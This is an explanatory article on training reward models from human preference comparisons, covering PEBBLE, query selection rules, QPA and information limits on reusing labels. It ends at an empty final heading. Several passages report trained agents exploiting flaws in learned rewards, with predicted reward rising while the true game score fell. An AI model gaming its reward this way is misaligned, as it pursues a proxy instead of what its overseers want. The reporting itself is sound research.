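# Using the policy to train reward models with less human feedback

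## How does a machine learn a reward from human comparisons, and what can its own policy add?

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the program instead learns this rule from a person, who looks at pairs of behaviours and picks the better one in each. The program fits a reward model (a function that scores behaviour) to these choices and uses the scores as its reward. The same method, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models using people's comparisons of written responses.

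The main reason to learn a reward from human comparisons is that people can recognise some goals much more easily than they can write them down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to express that goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation can lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Comparisons take human time, however. Contractors in that study spent 3 to 5 seconds on an average comparison and answered several hundred to several thousand of them per task. Much later research therefore tries to improve feedback efficiency, meaning how well the learner ends up performing for a given number of human labels.

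The example in what follows is the Walker, a walking robot in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated physics tasks. The robot's state at each moment consists of 24 numbers, and an action consists of six (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*). The policy is a neural network that takes in the state and returns a probability for each possible action. A segment is a short stretch of states and actions, typically 50 steps. In a query, a person compares two segments and says which is better. The benchmark has a true reward for the Walker, which favours an upright torso and forward speed, but the learner has no access to it.

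### From comparisons to a reward

The link between answers and rewards is almost always the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the reward model's score for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the sums of these scores over segments A and B. The model assumes that the person prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

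If segment A has a total of 3 and segment B a total of 2, then $e^3 \approx 20.1$, $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the probability of preferring A is 20.1/27.5, or about 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference in points likewise gives one player's chance of beating the other.

Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities agree with the labels as well as possible. With $y=1$ if the person chose A and $y=0$ if the person chose B, the loss for one query is the cross-entropy

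$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big],$$

and the training loss is its average over all labelled queries. In the worked case the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The derivative with respect to $R_A$ is $P(A \succ B)-y$, so a choice of A pushes A's total up with a force of 0.27, while a choice of B pushes it down with a force of 0.73. Answers that the model did not expect move it the most.

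The formula uses only the difference between totals, so totals of 13 and 12 give the same 0.73, and the reward model has no natural zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise notes that, for language models, adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and treating the raw score as a proxy.

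A label also constrains only the total reward over a segment. If the person prefers a segment in which the Walker takes two good steps and then stumbles, the label doesn't show which of the 50 moments led to that preference. The network has to infer how to divide the reward among them from overlaps between many labelled segments and from its own tendency to give similar states similar scores. With 100 labels, it relies a good deal on that tendency.

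The formula underestimates human error because it implies that errors vanish as the gap between totals grows. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. For language models, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same loss with one score for a whole response instead of the sum over steps.

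Scoring each behaviour separately can make a reward model worse at ranking them. *Robometer* (2026), a general reward model for robot videos, predicts the preferred video with a network that takes both as input. On unfamiliar data, this scored 0.655 on a measure of how well it ranked behaviours, against 0.325 for Bradley-Terry training. A policy in training still needs a score for one behaviour at a time, which Robometer gets from a separate output that estimates progress on the task. Nearly all the methods for simulated control discussed here keep the Bradley-Terry loss.

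### The training loop

*PEBBLE* (2021) introduced the procedure that most of this work builds on. The settings below are the ones Hu and colleagues used for the Walker.

1. For the first 9,000 steps the learner has no reward model and asks nobody anything. It trains the policy to make the entropy of the states it visits, $\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, as large as possible, which favours states it has rarely reached. An untrained policy produces incoherent movements with little variety, and a person who compares two of them can convey very little.

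2. The policy acts in the simulator. The learner stores each step in the replay buffer as a state, an action, the predicted reward and the next state.

3. Every 20,000 steps the learner draws pairs of 50-step segments from the buffer and sends ten pairs to the teacher. The usual rule is to pick pairs by ensemble disagreement, that is, pairs on which several separately initialised reward models differ most.

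4. The learner fits the reward models to all the labels gathered so far by minimising the cross-entropy loss. Implementations typically use three networks and squash each step's reward into the range from −1 to 1. A segment's total then lies between −50 and 50, and the totals of 3 and 2 in the worked case correspond to averages of only 0.06 and 0.04 per step.

5. The learner goes back through the replay buffer and overwrites every stored reward with the new model's score. This is relabelling. Without it, the policy would train on a mixture of scores from old and new reward models that contradict one another.

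6. The learner updates its Q-function, which estimates the total future reward after taking an action in a state. Each update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is an action that the policy would take there, and $\gamma = 0.99$ discounts the future slightly. The policy then shifts towards actions with high Q-values. The algorithm for this step is soft actor-critic, which also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. The loop returns to step 2.

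Relabelling lets the loop learn from less experience. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which train only on fresh behaviour and so cope more easily with a changing reward, but need far more experience. An off-policy learner such as PEBBLE can reuse everything in its buffer. The drawback is that step 3 draws queries from the whole buffer, which mixes the current policy's behaviour with that of every earlier policy, including the aimless exploration of step 1.

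*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) still keeps the exploration phase, the choice of queries by disagreement and the interval of 20,000 steps, with a budget of 500 queries. It changes the mathematics that joins steps 4 and 6, treating the choice of the reward model's parameters as an outer problem whose solution must account for the policy those parameters would produce.

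### Scripted teachers and label budgets

In most experiments, a scripted teacher answers the queries instead of a person. This program adds up the benchmark's true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. Its answers are free and immediate, and experimenters can also use the true reward to measure how good the final policy is. Some experiments do use people. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human answers per task for their simulated robots, and *PEBBLE* includes a Walker that a person trained with 200 queries.

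In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned the practice into a benchmark and pointed out its main weakness, that a teacher who never errs is unrealistic. They added five imperfect teachers. One answers at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so in the worked case it would choose A over B 73% of the time, while the perfect teacher always would. Another flips 10% of its answers. A third gives the most weight to the last moments of a segment, a fourth skips queries in which neither segment is any good, and a fifth declares near-ties equal. PEBBLE and a competing on-policy method performed fairly well when the labels were correct, but often poorly when some were wrong. On a four-legged robot, skipping queries and allowing ties gave better results than perfect labels did.

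Most results in this literature were obtained with the perfect teacher, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the methods work. This may not always be true, since Christiano and colleagues found that on some of their tasks human answers led to better policies than the true reward did, possibly because the raters gave credit for useful intermediate steps.

Label budgets vary by a factor of 100 with the difficulty of the task. Hu and colleagues allowed 100 labels for the Walker, 1,000 for a four-legged robot and 10,000 for a humanoid that only has to stand up. The humanoid's state consists of 67 numbers and its action of 21. At 3 to 5 seconds an answer, 100 labels take five to eight minutes and 10,000 take eight to fourteen hours. The table gives the returns (total true reward per episode) that they measured for PEBBLE and for the same algorithm trained directly on the true reward. The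 last column divides the first return by the second, which is how Lee and colleagues normalise results.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | True reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 60 | 205 | 949 | 0.22 |
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 949 | 0.41 |
| Walker, walk | 150 | 571 | 949 | 0.60 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 925 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid, stand | 5,000 | 28 | 503 | 0.06 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 503 | 0.77 |

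These are averages over five runs with a wide spread (the standard deviation for the Walker at 100 labels is 163), so small differences between methods mean little. The label budgets are also in the range where performance rises quickly with more labels. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose small budgets to make differences in feedback efficiency visible. A method that looks very strong at 100 labels may help much less when 1,000 are available.

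### What the policy can give back

In the loop as described, the reward model guides the policy, but the policy does little to improve the reward model. The loss in step 4 weights every labelled pair equally, while the policy only uses the scores of states it can reach and actions it might take. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this discrepancy between how the learner fits a reward and how it uses that reward may lead to worse policies. The policy and the Q-function trained alongside it could help reduce this discrepancy, since they reflect which states the learner visits and how much reward it expects from them.

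The policy can influence which of the learner's experiences get labelled. Suppose the Walker has learned to stand and is beginning to step. Its buffer still holds thousands of segments from when it lay on the floor, and a person could spend an afternoon ranking those. Hu and colleagues propose policy-aligned sampling, which takes queries from recent behaviour instead. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari and Thomas (2025) study the more general problem of choosing which samples to label with rewards to get the best final policy, when only a fraction can be labelled. They test several guides for selection, including how often a policy visits a state and partial estimates of value. Good selection came close to the optimal policy with far fewer labels than full supervision. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that optimising a policy can also change the distribution of later comparisons,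 whether or not anyone plans it.

The policy can also change how much the learner extracts from labels it has already bought. An auxiliary objective does this by adding a term to the reward model's loss,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy from above, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the addition, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ might depend on the Q-function. A related method called Meta-Reward-Net, which Hu and colleagues use as a comparison, adjusts the reward model according to how well the Q-function trained on it performs. Pseudo-labels extract more by a different route. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, take pairs of segments that no person has judged, let the reward model predict the winner, and train on the prediction as if it were a human label whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold such as 0.99. In SURF the policy supplies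 only the behaviour, but a policy or Q-function could equally well supply the labels.

A better-chosen query adds new information about human preferences to the data because a person answers it. Auxiliary objectives and pseudo-labels, however many the learner generates, add no human answers, which limits what they can achieve.

### The limit on reusing labels

The limit follows from a short argument in information theory. Let $r^*$ stand for what the person wants, $D$ for the labelled queries, $E$ for the environment data (every step the learner has recorded) and $\pi$ for the policy. The learner computes $\pi$ from $D$ and $E$, with some random numbers along the way that have nothing to do with the person. Anyone who held $D$ and $E$ could therefore run the same computation without learning anything more about the person, and so

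$$p(r^* \mid D, E, \pi) = p(r^* \mid D, E).$$

The policy contains no information about what people want beyond what is already in the human labels and the environment data. The same is true of the Q-function, the reward model and any pseudo-labels that these three produce.

Suppose all of the Walker's 100 labels compare falling with staying upright, and the policy trained on them has learned to hop. If the learner then uses this policy to label hopping as better than walking, the reward model becomes more confident that people prefer hopping, even though nobody has compared the two. More computation cannot reveal which gait people prefer.

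The equation conditions on the environment data because they can also contain hints about the goal. For example, a simulator that ends the episode whenever the robot falls reveals that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues modified their tasks slightly to keep the environment from encoding such information.

Auxiliary objectives and pseudo-labels can still be useful, because the equation describes an ideal learner that weighs every reward function allowed by the labels and the environment, and real training does much less. Gradient descent returns only one of the many functions that fit 100 comparisons, or three with an ensemble. The plain preference loss also uses only the labelled segments and ignores the rest of $E$, such as which states lead to which. The Q-function does depend on those transitions, so a term built from it can give the reward model information from the learner's data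 that the preference loss leaves out. Pseudo-labels probably work more like regularisation. As Park and colleagues explain, pseudo-labels push the model towards confident predictions on unlabelled behaviour.

Some evidence supports this reading. On the Walker task, Park and colleagues added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE and obtained faster learning and a better final policy from the same 100 human labels. SURF, which combines pseudo-labels with data augmentation, had a larger advantage with 50 or 100 labels than with 200 or 400. This would be expected if the gain comes from repairing a poor fit, since more labels leave less to repair. But the evidence is weak, because a baseline already close to the maximum score leaves little room for any method to improve on it.

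The argument does not apply when the policy contains knowledge from a source other than $D$ and $E$. A language model has trained on a vast amount of human writing before it compares any responses, and that writing contains a lot of information about what people approve of. The model's judgements can therefore in principle add information that the labels lack.

The closest test comes from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which updates a reward model for language models while the policy trains. When the updates used only pseudo-labels from the original reward model, they improved only slightly on ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding feedback from the policy produced a substantial gain in every experimental setting, and the paper concludes that the policy contributes valuable new information. This result fits the argument, but it does not isolate the effect of outside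 knowledge. The feedback may have helped mainly by keeping the reward model up to date with the changing policy, which would work even for a policy with no pre-training.

A robot's policy usually starts without any such knowledge, so the knowledge has to come from another model. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) takes preference labels from a pre-trained model that scores how well images match a written description of the task. These scores tend to rise as the robot nears its goal, but they are noisy and miss finer differences in progress. The method therefore still asks the teacher for some labels to correct them.

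## How well do queries chosen to improve the reward model work?

If old labels can provide only limited information, the obvious alternative is to choose new queries more carefully. The learner estimates which comparisons would improve the reward model most, then asks a person to label them. The policy generates the segments but isn't used to choose the comparisons. Any method that gives the policy a larger role has to do better than both this approach and choosing queries at random, which is surprisingly hard to beat.

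### The selection rules

Uniform sampling draws pairs of segments from the replay buffer at random. It needs no estimate of uncertainty and takes almost no computation.

Ensemble disagreement starts from a larger random batch. If the Walker's learner wants ten queries, it might draw 100 random pairs, have every reward model in the ensemble predict the winner of each, and send the person the ten pairs with the most widely spread predictions. For $K$ reward models that give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ with mean $\bar p$, the measure of spread is the variance

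$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

Christiano and colleagues chose queries to improve the reward model, but they called their selection rule a crude approximation, and in their experiments it made performance worse on some tasks.

Entropy selection can work with a single reward model. It favours the pairs whose predicted probability $p$ gives the highest entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

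which reaches its maximum of one bit at $p=0.5$. The learner therefore asks about the pairs that the model considers closest to a coin toss.

A pair can look like a coin toss for two reasons. The learner may not know what the person wants, or it may know quite well that the person hardly cares. Mutual-information selection separates the two by subtracting the average entropy of the individual models from the entropy of their mean prediction:

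$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}H(p_i).$$

The result is the number of bits by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. If every model predicts 0.5, the two terms cancel and the expected reduction is zero.

Suppose three reward models score two candidate pairs for the Walker. One pair shows two almost identical steps, and the other shows a hop and a shuffle.

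| | Two similar steps | A hop and a shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.20 |
| Variance | 0.002 | 0.087 |
| Entropy of the mean prediction | 1.00 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.005 bits | 0.28 bits |

Selecting by disagreement or by mutual information picks the hop and the shuffle by a wide margin. Selecting by entropy narrowly picks the two similar steps, although the answer would tell the learner almost nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise objects that entropy selection favours the questions that people are expected to answer most randomly. The objection has less force in simulation, because the perfect scripted teacher answers reliably however close the two totals are.

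### Results against random choice

*B-Pref*, by Lee and colleagues, reports the most favourable early comparison, which ran PEBBLE with several selection rules on the four-legged robot. Selecting queries by disagreement or by entropy gave the highest returns over ten runs. A rule that spreads queries as widely as possible over the recorded behaviour did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

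When the teacher declared near-ties equal and the budget was 2,000 queries, the two uncertainty-based rules received more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns. Ties are evidently informative, presumably because each one trains the reward model to predict two totals that are close together.

This comparison of selection rules covered only one robot. The tests with imperfect teachers covered four tasks (two with walking robots, and two in which a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole), but they compared PEBBLE with the on-policy method rather than comparing selection rules. Both learners chose their queries by disagreement, so their poor results with wrong labels suggest that choosing informative queries does not protect a learner from bad labels. It may even make bad labels more harmful, since a wrong answer to an informative query can mislead the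 model a lot. Asking more of the queries early or late in training also brought no large gain on most tasks.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that selecting clips by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random and slowed the reward model's updates. They therefore chose clips uniformly at random when they trained agents on nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons each. Having a person demonstrate the game first typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

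One reason for the mixed record may be that a small pool of candidates contains few queries that are much better than the rest. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) collected 100 labels from each of six people for a maze task and trained on 15 of those labels, chosen either at random or actively. Random choice did slightly better than disagreement on individual users' data. When all 600 labels were pooled, the two scored 122.5 and 122.6, against 134.6 for the true reward, while mutual information computed from an ensemble scored only 103.6. Disagreement consistently beat random choice on the full dataset, which offered vastly more pairs to choose from.

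The benefit of choosing queries also depends on whether the learner is more uncertain in some areas than in others. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to train world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. Active selection had clear targets when repairing an existing model, because the model was uncertain mainly where it had little data. A model trained from scratch was about equally uncertain everywhere, so selection offered little advantage.

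How much behaviour each query shows may matter more than which queries are chosen. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns several objectives at once from preferences, gained modestly from picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. Uniform sampling already recovered most of the achievable return, and the amount of behaviour shown in each query had a much larger effect.

The strongest evidence for selecting queries comes from measures of predictive accuracy. In a simulated human-robot system, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates how many queries a reward model needs before it mispredicts only 10% of preferences. Choosing queries at random took 958, choosing them by mutual information took 563, and a rule that also uses a learned model of the system's behaviour took 413. These savings depended on a flexible reward model. With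 a linear one, none of the three methods reduced the error to 10%.

For language models the evidence is divided too. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online direct preference optimisation, which updates the policy directly from comparisons of its own responses. Their active rule first chose the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in implicit reward. Compared with random choice, it did not consistently improve win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which lost about 10 points of benchmark accuracy on average under random choice and almost none under active choice. The drop under random choice varied enormously between runs, so the active rule seems to have prevented occasional collapses.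 Oh and colleagues tested only this rule, which differs from both disagreement and mutual information, and their random pairs already came from the current policy.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a better result for a separate reward model that picks the best of eight responses. With queries chosen by the paper's method, the reward model picked higher-scoring responses than it did with competing methods, although the margin over one established statistical design was smaller. The scores came from other reward models, so it is unclear how much of the gain people would notice.

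### Better uncertainty from a small subspace

Perhaps selection disappoints because three or five networks measure the learner's uncertainty poorly. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tests a more careful way to represent that uncertainty. Ideally, a learner would keep a probability distribution over all the reward network's parameters $\theta$. But even the paper's small network has roughly 5,000 parameters, so a full table of how they vary together would have about 25 million entries.

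They avoid this by restricting the parameters to

$$\theta = Az+\theta_*,$$

where $z$ has only 200 numbers. To find the fixed matrix $A$, they train the network briefly on eight labelled pairs, record its parameters along the way, and extract the main directions in which these moved. The endpoint of this training gives $\theta_*$. From then on the learner keeps a Gaussian distribution over $z$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a table of 40,000 entries is enough.

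For each query, the learner samples 100 reward models from this distribution and uses them to find the pair with the highest mutual information. After the answer $y$ it applies an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu+K(y-\hat y),\qquad K=\Sigma H^\top(H\Sigma H^\top+V)^{-1}.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted answer, $V$ is the assumed noise in the labels, and $H$ is the sensitivity of the prediction to each component of $z$. The covariance shrinks at the same time, and the learner never has to retrain on earlier answers. $H$ contains the factor $\hat y(1-\hat y)$, which approaches zero as the prediction nears 0 or 1. An answer that contradicts a confident prediction therefore changes the model very little, whereas under the ordinary cross-entropy loss such an answer changes it the most. This should reduce the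 effect of mistaken labels, but it could also make confident errors slow to correct.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks with simulated walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each learner could choose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and roughly 5 to 15% of the scripted teacher's answers were wrong. They measured success by the average log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out answers (the negative of the cross-entropy loss), which is zero for perfect prediction and −0.69 for guessing.

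The subspace method predicted held-out preferences better than most of its competitors. In a smaller test with five sampled models, its final log-likelihood was −0.22, compared with −0.52 for an ensemble of five networks. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 for the correct answer. The gap was much smaller with an ensemble of 100 networks, which scored −0.31 compared with −0.26 for the subspace method.

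Most of this gain did not come from choosing queries. Zhou and Biyik ran every method with random queries and again with chosen ones, and compared the areas under the learning curves, scaled to a common range. In the table, dropout varies one network's predictions by switching off random parts of it, the Laplace method fits a Gaussian around a trained network, and the last method samples only the final layer's parameters.

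| Method | Gain from choosing queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

Choosing queries instead of picking them at random helped the ensemble a lot but barely helped the subspace filter. With chosen queries for both, the filter led the ensemble by 0.05, so the filter with random queries would still have led the ensemble with chosen ones by about 0.04. Improving how the labels were fitted therefore helped more here than improving which queries were labeled. When Zhou and Biyik chose queries by disagreement or entropy instead of mutual information, the filter did no better than with random queries.

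Zhou and Biyik also tried crowdsourced labels from real people. Every method predicted these poorly, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. They suspect that the annotators wanted different things, which a model of a single person's preferences cannot represent.

### Why a better fit need not give a better policy

The final test was to train policies on the learned rewards using offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Although the learned rewards differed clearly in predictive accuracy, the policies performed about equally across the 12 tasks, and did as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse.

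The test may be part of the explanation. Offline algorithms tend to imitate their data, so they can do well on expert data while largely ignoring the reward. Zhou and Biyik checked for this by training policies with every reward set to zero. On most tasks these did worse than policies trained on the true reward, so the reward did matter there. But once several reward models are good enough to bring the policy close to true-reward performance, a more accurate model can improve it only slightly.

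Another, more general reason is that log-likelihood averages over all test pairs, while a policy depends on the comparison between its best options. Suppose the Walker can walk, shuffle or fall, and the person prefers them in that order.

| | Walk | Shuffle | Fall | Average loss over the three pairs | Best-scoring behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 3.0 | 3.2 | −3.0 | 0.27 | Shuffle |
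| Reward model B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.42 | Walk |

Model A has the lower loss because it predicts with near certainty that falling is worst. However, its one small error, in comparing walking with shuffling, leads the robot to the wrong gait. Model B is underconfident in every comparison but leads to the right gait.

The same point holds for whole policies. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the visitation distribution of policy $\pi$, with later steps discounted, and let $J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r^*(s,a)$ be its true return. Suppose $\pi^*$ is best for the true reward $r^*$ and $\hat\pi$ is best for the learned reward $\hat r$. Then

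$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\big[d_{\pi^*}(s,a)-d_{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big]\big[r^*(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\big].$$

To see why, write $r^*$ as $\hat r+(r^*-\hat r)$. On the $\hat r$ part, $\pi^*$ cannot do better than $\hat\pi$, since $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat r$. The other part is the reward model's error, weighted by the difference in how often the two policies visit each state. An error has no effect in a state that neither policy visits, or that both visit equally often. But $\hat\pi$ depends on $\hat r$, so if the model greatly overrates some unvisited state, the policy will learn to go there and the error will then have an effect.

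Ibarz and colleagues observed harmless errors of this kind in the game Q\*bert. A reward model trained on human answers could not reliably distinguish between the agent covering one tile and covering two in a 25-step clip. But the model's total reward over 1,000 steps agreed well with the game's score.

Mutual information ignores this distinction, since it values a bit about falling as highly as a bit about gait. Christiano and colleagues thought that queries should ideally maximise the expected value of information, which for a query $Q$ with answer $y$ can be written

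$$V(Q)=\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[J(\pi)\mid D,Q,y]\Big]-\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[J(\pi)\mid D].$$

A query has no value under this criterion if the same policy would remain best whatever the person answered. Computing a query's value exactly would require finding the best policy for each possible answer, which means 200 policies for 100 candidate pairs. Disagreement and mutual information avoid this computation by leaving out the policy. Hu and colleagues call this omission query-policy misalignment and blame it for some of the wasted labels.

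### The case for an accurate model anyway

A reward model may have uses beyond the policy it was trained with. An engineer might want to reuse it after changing the robot or the learning algorithm, and an auditor might want to know what it rewards in situations that the current policy never reaches. Both uses require the reward model to be accurate even where its errors don't harm the current policy's performance.

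Ibarz and colleagues found that reusing a trained reward model can fail badly. They froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game than training the agent and reward model together, although the new agents had a finished reward model from the start. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found behaviour that the frozen models scored highly, and the predicted reward rose while the game score fell. When the agent and reward model trained together, people could label such behaviour as soon as it became common.

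An auditor would also want to know where the reward model is unsure. On a walking task, the subspace method's predicted probabilities matched the frequency of correct predictions more closely than those of any competing method. However, its test pairs came from the same recorded behaviour as its queries, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy in states outside the recordings, which a new policy may well reach.

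## What is gained by asking about what the policy currently does?

If errors in the learned reward matter only for behaviour the policy produces, a learner with few labels could use them all on that behaviour. Hu and colleagues built Query-Policy Alignment (QPA) on this idea. QPA requests labels only for pairs drawn at random from the policy's recent behaviour, without estimating how much each label would improve the reward model.

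Christiano and colleagues had already drawn the pairs that people compared from the policy's latest trajectories. They reported that collecting feedback during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. PEBBLE also drew queries from old experience, so its queries were no longer limited to what the policy currently did. QPA returns to recent queries but keeps PEBBLE's off-policy learning.

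### Do ordinary queries miss the policy?

Hu and colleagues first looked for query-policy misalignment in a task simple enough to plot. A point starts at (1, 1) on a plane and should reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible. Each step changes each coordinate by at most 1, so nine diagonal steps are enough. The true reward is the negative distance to the goal. The learner gets eight labels, one at a time, and each label compares two five-step segments, so the teacher judges only 80 steps in the whole run.

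One experiment compared PEBBLE trained with uniform sampling, ensemble disagreement and policy-aligned sampling. The first query was random in every case. In the next few queries, the segments chosen uniformly or by disagreement typically lay outside the region that the current policy visited. The policy-aligned segments came from inside it, and the learner that used them performed much better.

The learned reward differed from the true one, but it penalised detours more strictly. The true reward gives little guidance from one step to the next. A sideways step from (5, 5) to (6, 4) changes it only from −7.07 to −7.21, and most of the penalty for such a step comes later, through the delay in reaching the goal.

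QPA's advantage may be fragile even in a simple task. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) reports that, in its own 2D navigation test with eight labels, the average return was −235 for QPA and −196 for PEBBLE. QPA led only with ten labels. With five runs and standard deviations of 155 for QPA and 96 for PEBBLE, the eight-label result doesn't establish that PEBBLE is better, but it doesn't support QPA either.

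To look for misalignment in harder tasks, Hu and colleagues measured how probable the current policy made the actions in the queried segments (their log-likelihood) at each round of queries. They did this on two Walker tasks, walking and running, and on Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. PEBBLE's queries had a low likelihood throughout. When PEBBLE took its queries from recent behaviour instead, both the likelihood and the return rose substantially.

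The rise in likelihood was almost certain, since recent versions of the policy had produced those segments, so the rise in return is more informative. Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of misalignment because it covers actions but not states. Suppose the Walker no longer falls, but would still thrash its legs as before if laid on the floor. An old segment of thrashing would have a high likelihood, even though the policy never reaches that situation. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts the diagnosis and uses the policy's likelihood to choose the queries.

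Hu and colleagues attribute the often small advantage of carefully chosen queries over random ones to misalignment. Misalignment can't fully explain this, because Lee and colleagues found that choosing queries by disagreement clearly beat uniform sampling on the four-legged robot. Both rules took their queries from the same stored experience, so misalignment should have hurt both. Stale queries may lower the performance of every selection rule without removing the differences between them.

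### How QPA works

QPA changes about 20 lines of PEBBLE's code. The table compares the two methods under the settings that Hu and colleagues used on the Walker.

| | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of queries | Latest 100 episodes | Latest 10 episodes |
| Choice of pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Random |
| Number of reward models | 3 | 1 |
| Training pairs per human label | 1 | 20 cropped copies |
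| Steps in each Q-function update | 1,024 from the replay buffer | 512 from the replay buffer, 512 from the latest 10 episodes |

The PEBBLE implementation that Hu and colleagues ran draws queries from a separate store of the latest 100 episodes, although PEBBLE is usually described as drawing them from the whole replay buffer. QPA shrinks this store to the latest ten episodes. On the Walker task, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the learner asks for labels every 20,000 steps, so 100 episodes reach back over five rounds of queries, while ten cover only the second half of the time since the previous round. All of QPA's candidates therefore come from a policy that has already trained for a while on the newest reward model. If PEBBLE draws a random pair of segments from its full store, the chance that both are this recent is only about 1%.

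A stricter version would run the current policy before each round of queries and ask for feedback only on those episodes. Hu and colleagues rejected this because the extra episodes require more simulator time. The ten episodes they use were collected while the policy was still changing, so the queries are only nearly on-policy.

**Recent experience in Q-function updates.** QPA draws half of each training batch from the same ten recent episodes, a technique that Hu and colleagues call hybrid experience replay. It samples the other half from the whole replay buffer, which includes those ten. If the buffer holds 100 episodes, the latest ten supply 55% of the batch, compared with 10% under uniform sampling, and each recent step is 11 times as likely to enter a batch as an older one. This is meant to make the Q-function most accurate in the region where the reward model has just received labels.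 Once the label budget runs out, QPA returns to uniform sampling.

QPA cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets from each labelled pair of 50-step segments and gives each new pair the original label, so 100 human labels yield 2,000 training pairs. The two snippets in a pair have the same length, between 35 and 45 steps, but they can start at different points. The technique comes from SURF, whose code makes only one cropped copy of each pair.

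The cropped copies contain no new human judgements, and some of them have the wrong label. Suppose segment A earns 1 per step for 44 steps and then nothing because the robot stumbles, while segment B earns 0.9 per step for all 50 steps. The totals are 44 and 45, so the teacher prefers B. But in the first 40 steps A earns 40 and B only 36, and a copy cropped to those steps is still labelled as a preference for B. If such reversals are rare, cropping helps because it gives the network many slightly different versions of each comparison, which makes it harder to fit the label by memorising one particular moment.

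### What the error bound covers

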